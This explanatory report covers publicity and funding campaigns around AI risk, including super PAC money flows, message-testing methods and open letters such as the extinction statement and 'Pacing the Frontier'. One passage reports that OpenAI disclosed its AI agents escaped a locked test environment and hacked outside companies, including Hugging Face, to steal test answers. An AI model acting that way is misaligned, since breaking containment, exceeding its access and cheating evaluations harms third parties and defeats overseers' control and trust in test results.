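# How publicity campaigns have shaped public and policy views of AI risk

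## What counts as a publicity campaign, and how its effect is measured

A publicity campaign is an organised effort to change what a large audience thinks or does. Since 2023, AI companies, their investors, advocacy groups and think tanks have paid professionals to run such campaigns about the risks of AI. Early campaigns relied mostly on open letters and the news coverage that followed, and later ones added advertising and election spending. Most of the documented activity is American, with Britain second and less on record for the European Union.

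Researchers were studying campaigns long before AI, usually ones about smoking, seat belts or drugs. In *Public Communication Campaigns*, Rice and Atkin (2009) define them as deliberate attempts to inform, persuade or motivate a large and fairly well-defined audience, within a given period, through organised communication that involves mass media. They add that campaigns generally serve noncommercial ends, which fits AI badly because companies that sell AI pay for campaigns on both sides of the argument. AI campaigns can still be identified by four features: paid staff or an agency, a chosen message, a target audience and a budget.

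A computer scientist who publishes an estimate of the danger from AI, or answers a reporter's question about it, is taking part in ordinary debate. The same opinion becomes campaign material when an organisation condenses it and pays people to put it in front of a chosen audience. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) combined the two. Turing Award winners and heads of AI laboratories signed one sentence about extinction, and their views belong to scientific debate. The release itself, with its headline about nuclear war and its press contact, was publicity. Calling something a campaign implies nothing about whether the message is true or the sponsor sincere.

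Coffman (2002), in *Public Communication Campaign Evaluation*, separates campaigns that try to change a person's own behaviour, such as smoking, from "public will" campaigns, which try to get the public to push officials to act. Nearly all campaigns about AI risk are public will campaigns, which Coffman found that evaluators understood much less well. Safety campaigns press for limits, testing or oversight of advanced AI, while acceleration campaigns press for faster development and for lighter or purely federal regulation. Much of the disagreement between them is about extinction risk (often called existential risk), the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

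### Who campaigns, and for what

AI companies and their investors have the most direct commercial stake, and they disagree with one another. The president of OpenAI and several of its investors fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Its supporters prefer the term "national regulatory framework", which the news outlet NOTUS describes as a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. Safety campaigns can have commercial sponsors too. Anthropic, a rival developer, backs the opposing network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.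 Its money went to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" non-profit, which may campaign on issues and need not publish its donors. WYSU (2026) reported that this group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards".

Safety advocacy groups are non-profits that want governments to act on the dangers of AI, but their demands differ. The Future of Life Institute has called for a pause in training large models. The Center for AI Safety wants governments to treat extinction risk as a global priority. The Seismic Foundation wants voters to demand rules, and its staff argue that campaigners will be more effective if they talk about jobs and children rather than extinction.

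Think tanks aim at a narrower audience of lawmakers, their staff, officials and the journalists who cover them. They want legislators to use their analysis when drafting bills, whether to require testing of AI models or to stop the states from requiring it. Research and campaigning are hardest to tell apart in the work of think tanks. A policy paper may be disinterested, or it may be part of a funded campaign whose message was settled in advance. Rice and Atkin describe "invisible clients", organisations that use public relations without any open link to the message, such as the tobacco industry. If a think tank does not name its funders, readers cannot rule out such a client.

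### From money to law

A campaign starts with money, which pays for people to choose a message and place it where the audience will come across it. If that works, public opinion shifts, candidates notice at election time, and legislators write or drop laws. Coffman describes much the same theory behind public will campaigns, in which the media's agenda shapes the public's, which in turn shapes that of policymakers.

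A campaign can fail at any step between reaching the public and changing policy. Millions may see an advert without being persuaded, and people who worry about AI may still vote on the price of food. Campaigners can also bypass public opinion by briefing lawmakers privately or by spending through super PACs. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the AI super PACs' method to the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund, spent it against candidates who favoured unwelcome rules, and supported allies in both parties. Such spending can frighten legislators even if no voter changes their mind about AI.

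The main events run as follows.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause on training large models. Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, promotes it to the institute's 25,000-plus newsletter subscribers.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
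- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, after campaigns for and against it.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches. Public First follows some months later, with the aim of countering it.
- During 2025: two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws fail.
- February 2026: Anthropic announces its gift to Public First Action, on condition that the group does not spend it on elections.
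- June 2026: the two networks fight over a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, loses.
- 3 November 2026: the US midterm elections.

### Frames, salience and media

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises. The Center for AI Safety's statement placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which presented it as a threat to the human species. A message about a teenager and a chatbot presents AI as a danger to children, and one about China presents AI development as a race. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals. They describe "framing contests", in which groups compete to establish their preferred frames. One of the three main contests they found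 was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, regardless of which side they take. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public broadly favours strong AI regulation but ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Politicians can therefore ignore that preference with little political risk. When salience is low, they argue, elites and institutions mostly settle the outcome. This helps campaigns that are behind in the polls, and it gives safety groups a reason to spend money on making people care more, even where most already agree with them.

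Earned media is news coverage that a campaign gets without paying the outlet. For example, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in full on the day of its release. Paid media is advertising and sponsored posts that a campaign buys, such as the adverts that Leading the Future's network ran against Bores. Earned media carries the outlet's credibility, but the campaign doesn't control how the reporter words the story or what else it includes. A campaign controls every word of paid media, but the audience can tell, or at least suspect, that someone bought the space.

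### What each kind of evidence can show

Campaigns often report their own activity, such as adverts bought, articles placed and "media impressions". Coffman notes that media impressions count everyone who might have seen the material. The figure therefore measures effort, and would be the same even if nobody had seen the material.

In a trend poll, pollsters put the same question to fresh samples of people at intervals. If the wording and sampling stay constant, the results can show that opinion moved and roughly how far, but not why. The sponsor also matters, because whoever pays for a poll usually chooses the questions. Questioning the same people before and after a message also leaves the cause of any change uncertain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on extinction risk and found more concern at the end than at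 the start. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the before-and-after comparison has no matching group that heard a different talk.

MaxDiff is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling of a few messages. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for two campaigning organisations and a Brussels think tank, used it on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of 18 messages drawn at random, so each person saw each message three or four times on average. A message that people pick as best and as worst equally often scores about zero. Forcing a choice stops respondents from rating everything highly, so the method ranks messages well. But the ranking doesn't show whether the top message persuades people or the bottom one fails to, because MaxDiff does not record what respondents thought about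 AI policy before or after seeing the messages.

A dial test is a focus group whose members turn a dial as they listen to record their approval moment by moment. A speechwriter can use it to see which phrase lost the audience's approval. But the group is usually small, and people can approve of a sentence without changing their minds. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) warn in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* that focus groups and consultants' intuition may not reliably reveal which message persuades.

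To measure whether a message changes people's views, campaigners need a randomised message experiment, which assigns people by chance to see the message or not and then compares their answers. Chance makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than sampling noise is the effect of the message. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split evenly, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points either way, and reducing it to one point takes roughly 19,000 people per group. Effects are often smaller than 4.4 points. Across 146 advertising experiments by Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, Hewitt and colleagues found average shifts in vote choice of between 0.8 and 2.3 points. Several of the researchers worked for the company that ran the tests. They measured the shifts straight after viewing and expect much smaller ones in real campaigns, where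 people half-watch an advert and then see the other side's.

Careful experiments also include a check that they could have detected a change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a briefing packet. Most packets differed in whether they described AI in human terms. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe risks to test whether a single reading session could shift views at all. Without such a check, a finding of no effect might only mean that the test was not sensitive enough.

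None of these methods measures a campaign's effect on legislation. To study that, journalists and researchers use drafts, votes, lobbying records and interviews to reconstruct how a bill passed or failed. A good reconstruction can show that a group's wording turned up in the final text, or that a sponsor changed position a week after a meeting. The interviews need care, because lobbyists and advocates have reason to exaggerate their part in a win. Researchers also can't observe what Congress would have done without the campaign. NOTUS attributes the failure of the 2025 pre-emption push to bipartisan opposition, which is plausible, but that leaves open how much of the opposition the campaigns created.

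### An invented example

Suppose a safety group wants its state to require outside testing of chatbots, and it runs a MaxDiff survey on six messages. "No chatbot should come between a parent and a child" ranks first, and "Toys must pass a safety test before sale, and chatbots need not" ranks last.

The group then pays for a randomised experiment with 5,000 people in each arm. Support for the bill is 62% among people who saw no message, 62% among those who saw the parent message, and 67% among those who saw the toy message. The parent message did best in the survey because people who already backed the bill liked hearing their own view put well, while the toy message told some of the others something new. The National Communication Association describes this problem in research on anti-smoking messages, where high ratings from people who already believe a message measure their prior attitude.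 Professional experience does little to prevent this mistake, since political practitioners did no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

The group runs the parent message anyway, because the director loves it. Over three months the share of residents who are very concerned about AI rises from 40% to 48%, and the group credits the adverts in its next fundraising letter. But during those months a lawsuit over a teenager's death leads the national news, and concern rises from 41% to 49% in a neighbouring state where nobody runs any adverts. Subtracting one rise from the other gives (48 − 40) − (49 − 41) = 0. The adverts therefore appear to have had no effect, assuming that concern would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states.

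The same subtraction can reveal an effect that a trend poll hides. If an acceleration campaign had run instead, and concern had stayed at 40% while the neighbouring state's rose by eight points, a poll of the first state alone would show no change. The campaign would seem to have failed, when it might have held concern down by eight points.

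## Who pays for the campaigns and how the money is routed

Donors in the United States can route campaign money through several kinds of legal entity, and their choice determines how much the public can find out. Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, while non-profits report far less. Most of the documented AI campaign money is in two networks, Leading the Future on the acceleration side and Public First on the safety side. Both combine super PACs with a non-profit.

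| Vehicle | Must it name its donors? | What it may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Yes, above $200 a year | Spend without limit on elections, but not with candidates | Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission; Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC |
| 501(c)(4) group | No | Campaign on issues; elections may not be its main activity | Build American AI; Public First Action |
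| Company PAC | Yes, above $200 a year | Give limited sums directly to candidates | AnthroPAC |
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | No | Research and education, never support for a candidate | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety |

### The acceleration side

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025 and announced about $100 million in funding. It took its method and some of its people from the cryptocurrency industry's election campaign. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks such spending, notes that the two networks share a strategist. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the connection to former staff of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm.

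Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog that favours stricter limits on election money, listed the few donors in a complaint to the FEC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. These donations total $125.1 million. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, also reports a total of $125 million, based on the filings.

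This total is probably $50 million too high. Election law attributes a partnership's gift to the partners as well as to the firm, so the $50 million under the firm's name looks like the same money as the $25 million under each founder's. Citation Needed put the receipts of the network's three super PACs at $75.8 million in July 2026. The listed gifts add up to almost exactly that if one counts the firm's gift once and adds two smaller gifts to the affiliates: $250,000 from a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software firm Palantir, and $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. Leading the Future also had roughly $51 million left in April after passing about $23 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If it had received $125 million, it should have had about $100 million left.

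Leading the Future's fundraising claims are harder to reconcile with its filings. A spokesperson told Rozen of Reuters in February 2026 that it had raised $125 million, and by April it claimed more than $140 million for the whole network. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that the network's super PACs had disclosed $50 million in the filings available until mid-April. The gap might come from pledges, or from gifts to the network's non-profit, which outsiders can't check.

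Leading the Future mostly leaves the advertising to its affiliates. Koltai found that it had paid out roughly $52 million by early November, including $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. The same donors could therefore pay for one advert praising a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another praising a Republican as one of the movement's warriors.

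Those two committees then sent nearly all their money to two companies. When the Campaign Legal Center complained in May, 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants and 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both use mail centres in Nevada as their address, neither has a website, and neither appears to have a client outside the network. By late October 2026, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of the filings.

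A super PAC must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. It usually need not report whom its vendors pay. The FEC allowed this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, because the campaign's media firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions and exist to hide the real vendors. It cites Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate who used his media firm to pay a phone-bank company with ties to the white supremacist David Duke, so that the company's name would not appear in his reports.

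The law is less settled than the complaint implies. In an earlier case about a pro-Trump committee, three commissioners voted to dismiss because they believed a committee must name the final payee only when the intermediary is a mere conduit. No investigator has established what Lantern and Summit Ridge do with the money. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC can't rule on the complaint because it lacks a quorum.

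The network's non-profit, Build American AI, appeared in October 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* cited a person familiar with the non-profit's plans, who said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, mostly to promote federal rather than state regulation. Leading the Future pays for some of its work, and the public cannot see who else does.

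Other money for AI acceleration comes from outside this network. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate committee for California. These focus on state politicians, who write most American AI law, and they disclose Meta as the donor. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group that promotes President Trump's AI agenda, has said it plans to spend $100 million. Only part of that could go to elections, and the group does not have to disclose its donors.

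### The protest at OpenAI

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes how the decision emerged, drawing on reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Brockman had said he was giving in a personal capacity, but OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May, Brockman told an interviewer that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

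Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for staff on 1 June. The published post stated that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC he and his wife had funded had become such a distraction, and that they had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. The public learned of Brockman's decision only on 30 September.

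The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Brockman's own message is better evidence, since in it he ties the decision to the effect on colleagues. He didn't say that he had changed his mind about regulation, and his phrase "at this time" implied that he could reverse the decision later. The loss did not leave the network short of money, as it still reported $34 million in cash across its committees shortly before the election.

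### The safety side

Philanthropists paid for the early safety campaigns, years before any AI company did. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute received a windfall in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu tokens, a joke currency then at the height of a boom. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money as an early Skype engineer, co-founded the institute and supports many smaller groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, so philanthropic and commercial funding overlapped.

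Because of tax law, most of this money went to charities, which spent it on research, fellowships and public education. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) group earn no tax deduction, and many foundations cannot make them. Groups that lobbied openly had a harder time raising money. The Center for AI Policy, which held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff to argue for a licensing law, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

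Public First Action, set up in late 2025 by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, brought election money to the safety side. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. News reports assumed that the money would pay for election adverts. In April Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from contributing to election campaigns. Anthropic then disclosed for the first time that it had forbidden any use of the money to influence federal elections. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First until then by making it look like a match for its rival. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated openly that neither gift may pay for efforts to elect or defeat a candidate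 at any level of government.

The restriction on Anthropic's money matters less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) group can't make elections its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education therefore lets it spend nearly a dollar from other donors on elections. The group also doesn't have to use unrestricted gifts to pay for that education.

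Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the ten days around the defeat of Alex Bores in New York, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If the claim is right, about $60 million came from other donors, whom the group does not have to name.

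A smaller amount of money goes directly to the super PACs, which do name their donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. Anthropic staff can also contribute to AnthroPAC, an ordinary company PAC that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports a legal cap of $5,000 per person per year, which keeps AnthroPAC far smaller than the super PACs.

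Koltai found that, by early November, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. Public First PAC passed most of its money to the other two PACs.

### Following a dollar to an advertisement

Leading the Future reports Ben Horowitz's $25 million to the FEC under his name. When it passes money to American Mission, both committees report the transfer. American Mission also reports its payments to Summit Ridge. For example, American Mission (2026) listed $48,951.63 to Summit Ridge on 16 July 2026 for "P2P messaging" (text messages to individual voters) in a Wyoming race. The public record stops there, because Summit Ridge doesn't have to reveal who wrote the texts, who sent them or how much of the money it kept.

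When someone gives money to Public First Action without restricting its use, the group publishes nothing about the gift. It can pass the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which reports Public First Action as the donor. When the PAC spends the money, for example on an online advert for Colin Allred, a Democratic candidate in Texas, it must report the vendor. The public can therefore trace the advert to Public First Action but not to the person who gave the money.

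Anthropic's money cannot take that route, but it could pay for an advert like the one in which Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to phone him about AI safeguards. Although such an advert praises a politician in an election year, it can count as education because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

### The dispute over hidden funding

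Critics of the safety side describe it as a "doomer" network, in which a few rich donors with the same beliefs pay for many organisations that look independent. When Build American AI launched, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, promised to expose "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". The critics are right that a handful of philanthropists funded much of the field, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* links several of the named super PAC donors to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the world's most serious risks. But concentrated funding doesn't show that the donors bought the opinions, since funders tend to pick people who already agree with them. The collapse of the Center for AI Policy also doesn't fit well with the idea of a disciplined network, although the center's own hiring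 mistakes may have cost it support.

The more damaging criticism concerns secrecy and comes from Transformer, a publication that takes AI risk seriously. It calculated in April that at least $5.5 million from unidentified donors had reached the super PACs through Public First Action. By November the sum had grown to $24.3 million, all of which should have come from donors other than Anthropic, since Anthropic had barred its own money from elections. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". That is true of Washington, but it is a weak defence for a group that lists transparency first among the policy issues on its website.

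Safety groups and their allies make the opposite charge, that the acceleration campaign is an industry front. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accuses Build American AI of using undisclosed payments to online creators to pass off industry talking points as independent opinion. The title overstates OpenAI's and Palantir's roles. The Brockmans gave their own money, OpenAI has disowned the group, and the documented Palantir link is Lonsdale's $250,000 contribution. Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a national framework that creates jobs and protects families. Their super PACs are more open about donors than their rivals' are, because every large gift appears in the filings under a real name. But Moffatt and Vlasto offer no comparable disclosure for Build American AI's donors or for the vendors behind the Delaware companies.

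Citation Needed reports that some people also suspect the rules Anthropic favours would help its business. Anthropic's proposals would let governments slow or block dangerous models, including its own, and would impose civil penalties. A company that wanted only to burden smaller competitors would not normally ask for that much, though a well-funded developer can afford compliance more easily than a new one.

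### Comparing the totals

Public comparisons of how much money each side has often use totals that cover different things. An organisation's own fundraising total may include pledges and non-profit money, while an FEC total covers only super PACs.

| Measure | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Own claim, whole network | Over $140m (April 2026) | Over $80m (June 2026) |
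| Received by the three super PACs | $75.8m (July 2026) | At least $27.7m (November 2026) |
| Spent by them on election messages | $24.7m (July 2026) | $20.8m (July 2026) |

The $27.7 million is a minimum. It consists of $24.3 million from Public First Action plus $3.4 million that Public First PAC must have received from others, since it paid out $4.4 million after getting only $1 million from the non-profit. Adding up the three committees' receipts would count the transfers between them twice. In July, Citation Needed listed only $9.2 million in receipts for the same committees, less than half of what they had already spent. This is probably because super PACs must report election spending within a day or two but their donors weeks later.

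The acceleration network had raised nearly three times as much election money as its rival, but by the middle of the year it had spent only about a fifth more. The gap in total resources is smaller, if the two groups' own figures are accurate, and Anthropic's July gift narrowed it further. Including Meta's committees would widen it again.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers as one industry that has given over $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-money groups, and it argues that both drown out ordinary voters. Its total may be too high if it repeats the double count in the May complaint. The two networks disagree about whether states should be able to regulate AI, so treating them as one industry hides a difference in what the money is for. Their spending is small relative to the election as a whole. It came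 to about $59 million on primaries and the general election by 26 October, roughly half of one per cent of the $11 billion that Koltai gives for political advertising in the midterms, though they concentrated it on a limited number of races.

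## Public warnings from scientists, authors and AI company leaders

A campaign can reach a national audience without a super PAC's budget by writing a warning, persuading well-known people to sign it, and relying on unpaid media coverage. Safety campaigners have done this repeatedly since 2023, and AI company leaders now issue many of the most quoted warnings themselves.

### How a warning becomes news

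The organiser begins with a short text, because several hundred people will rarely agree on a long one. Each extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stronger controls on AI, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the more explicit the text is about the danger, the fewer prominent people will sign it. A news story can also quote a short text in full, which leaves reporters less room to reword it.

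Signatures make a public warning newsworthy. Writers had warned for years that AI might kill everyone, but newspapers seldom treated it as news until 2023, when reporters could write that the head of the company behind ChatGPT agreed. Organisers therefore recruit the best-known people before publication and put them at the top of the list. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from AI company employees, opened with 20 of its 1,171 names, mostly chief scientists, founders and senior managers, along with personal comments that reporters could quote. Because the organisers thought it was "cooler", they listed one OpenAI employee by the online pseudonym "roon", although the employee had signed with a real name.

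Before launching a public warning, organisers often send the text to journalists under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so that many stories appear at once. Or they offer it to one outlet as an exclusive, which usually gets a more prominent story. When more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, they shared their letter with Semafor first (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Company leaders also give journalists early access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Axios a 38-page essay on AI's dangers before he published it (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

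Once a story about the letter runs, reporters ask ministers and press secretaries for a reaction, and their answers become a second story. A sympathetic official may later quote the letter in a speech, which gives the campaign's wording the standing of government policy. But officials tend to quote what they already believe, so a quotation doesn't prove that the letter changed anyone's mind.

### The pause letter, March 2023

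In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the possibility that machines would replace humanity.

More than a thousand people had signed the letter by the time most newspapers covered it in late March, and the total later passed 30,000. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Because anyone could sign online, some early signatures were false, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Musk's signature drew the most coverage but was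 also the easiest to criticize, since he had helped fund the institute and had incorporated a new AI company that same month. Other critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, argued that the letter exaggerated the power of AI and distracted from the harm companies were already doing.

No major laboratory announced the pause that the letter demanded. In May the chief executive of OpenAI, Sam Altman, told senators that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he had also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. The clearest official response came in April from a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though they found parts of it alarmist, and they made a milder request, asking the American president and the head of the European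 Commission to convene a global summit.

Amodei now wants a slowdown, but he thinks the 2023 proposal was mistaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that laboratories would have had little use for the extra time, because models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue what their makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

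### The extinction statement, May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not ask for a pause, a law or an agency, which allowed Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to sign it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, also a Turing Award winner, had left Google at the start of the month so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. More than 350 people signed at launch.

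Officials quickly took up the one-sentence statement. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud in her State of the Union address that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech in October, days before the Bletchley Park summit.

The British government's interest predated the statement, though. Six days before its release, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety probably gave him authoritative wording for a position he was already moving towards, and it is impossible to know how far he would have gone without it. The brevity that won the signatures also made the statement easy to endorse. Its signatories went on training larger models, and governments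 could repeat it without passing a binding law. The Bletchley declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand in its statement of 22 October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

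Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, but the organisers had put most of their effort into finding people who would surprise readers. The more than 800 signatories included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent figures on the American right; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The institute released its own poll at about the same time, which gave reporters a figure to publish alongside the names.

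No government adopted the ban, but the coalition outlasted the news coverage. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, pointed to a later declaration of AI policy priorities that had support from Bannon, Beck, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, labour unions and a conservative think tank. The newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the fear of extinction. They agreed on broad aims such as keeping humans in charge, which attract a wide coalition more easily than a prohibition does.

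### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

Employees of the AI companies wrote the next letter. In June 2026 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which the agents hacked to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The employees published their letter a week later.

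They warned that companies might soon automate AI research itself, making AI systems' abilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

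The organisers chose their wording carefully. Mowshowitz points out that they separated preparing to act from acting, used "pacing" rather than "pause" or "slowdown", and did not state the full scale of the danger. This let employees sign even if they doubted that a slowdown was necessary. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

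ABC7 Los Angeles ran CNN's report under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although the employees had asked for tools, not a slowdown. Other outlets were more exact. NBC News, Bloomberg and Politico all used the verb "pace" in headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. This suggests that choosing an unusual word worked with most editors.

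Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the letter's organisers had conceded too much to get signatures. He objected to the claim in its opening sentence that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, its engineers would not begin a joint warning by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have lost important signatories.

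The letter's main strength was its signatories, who included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior safety staff at Google. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

Support was uneven, which the total does not show. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

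| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

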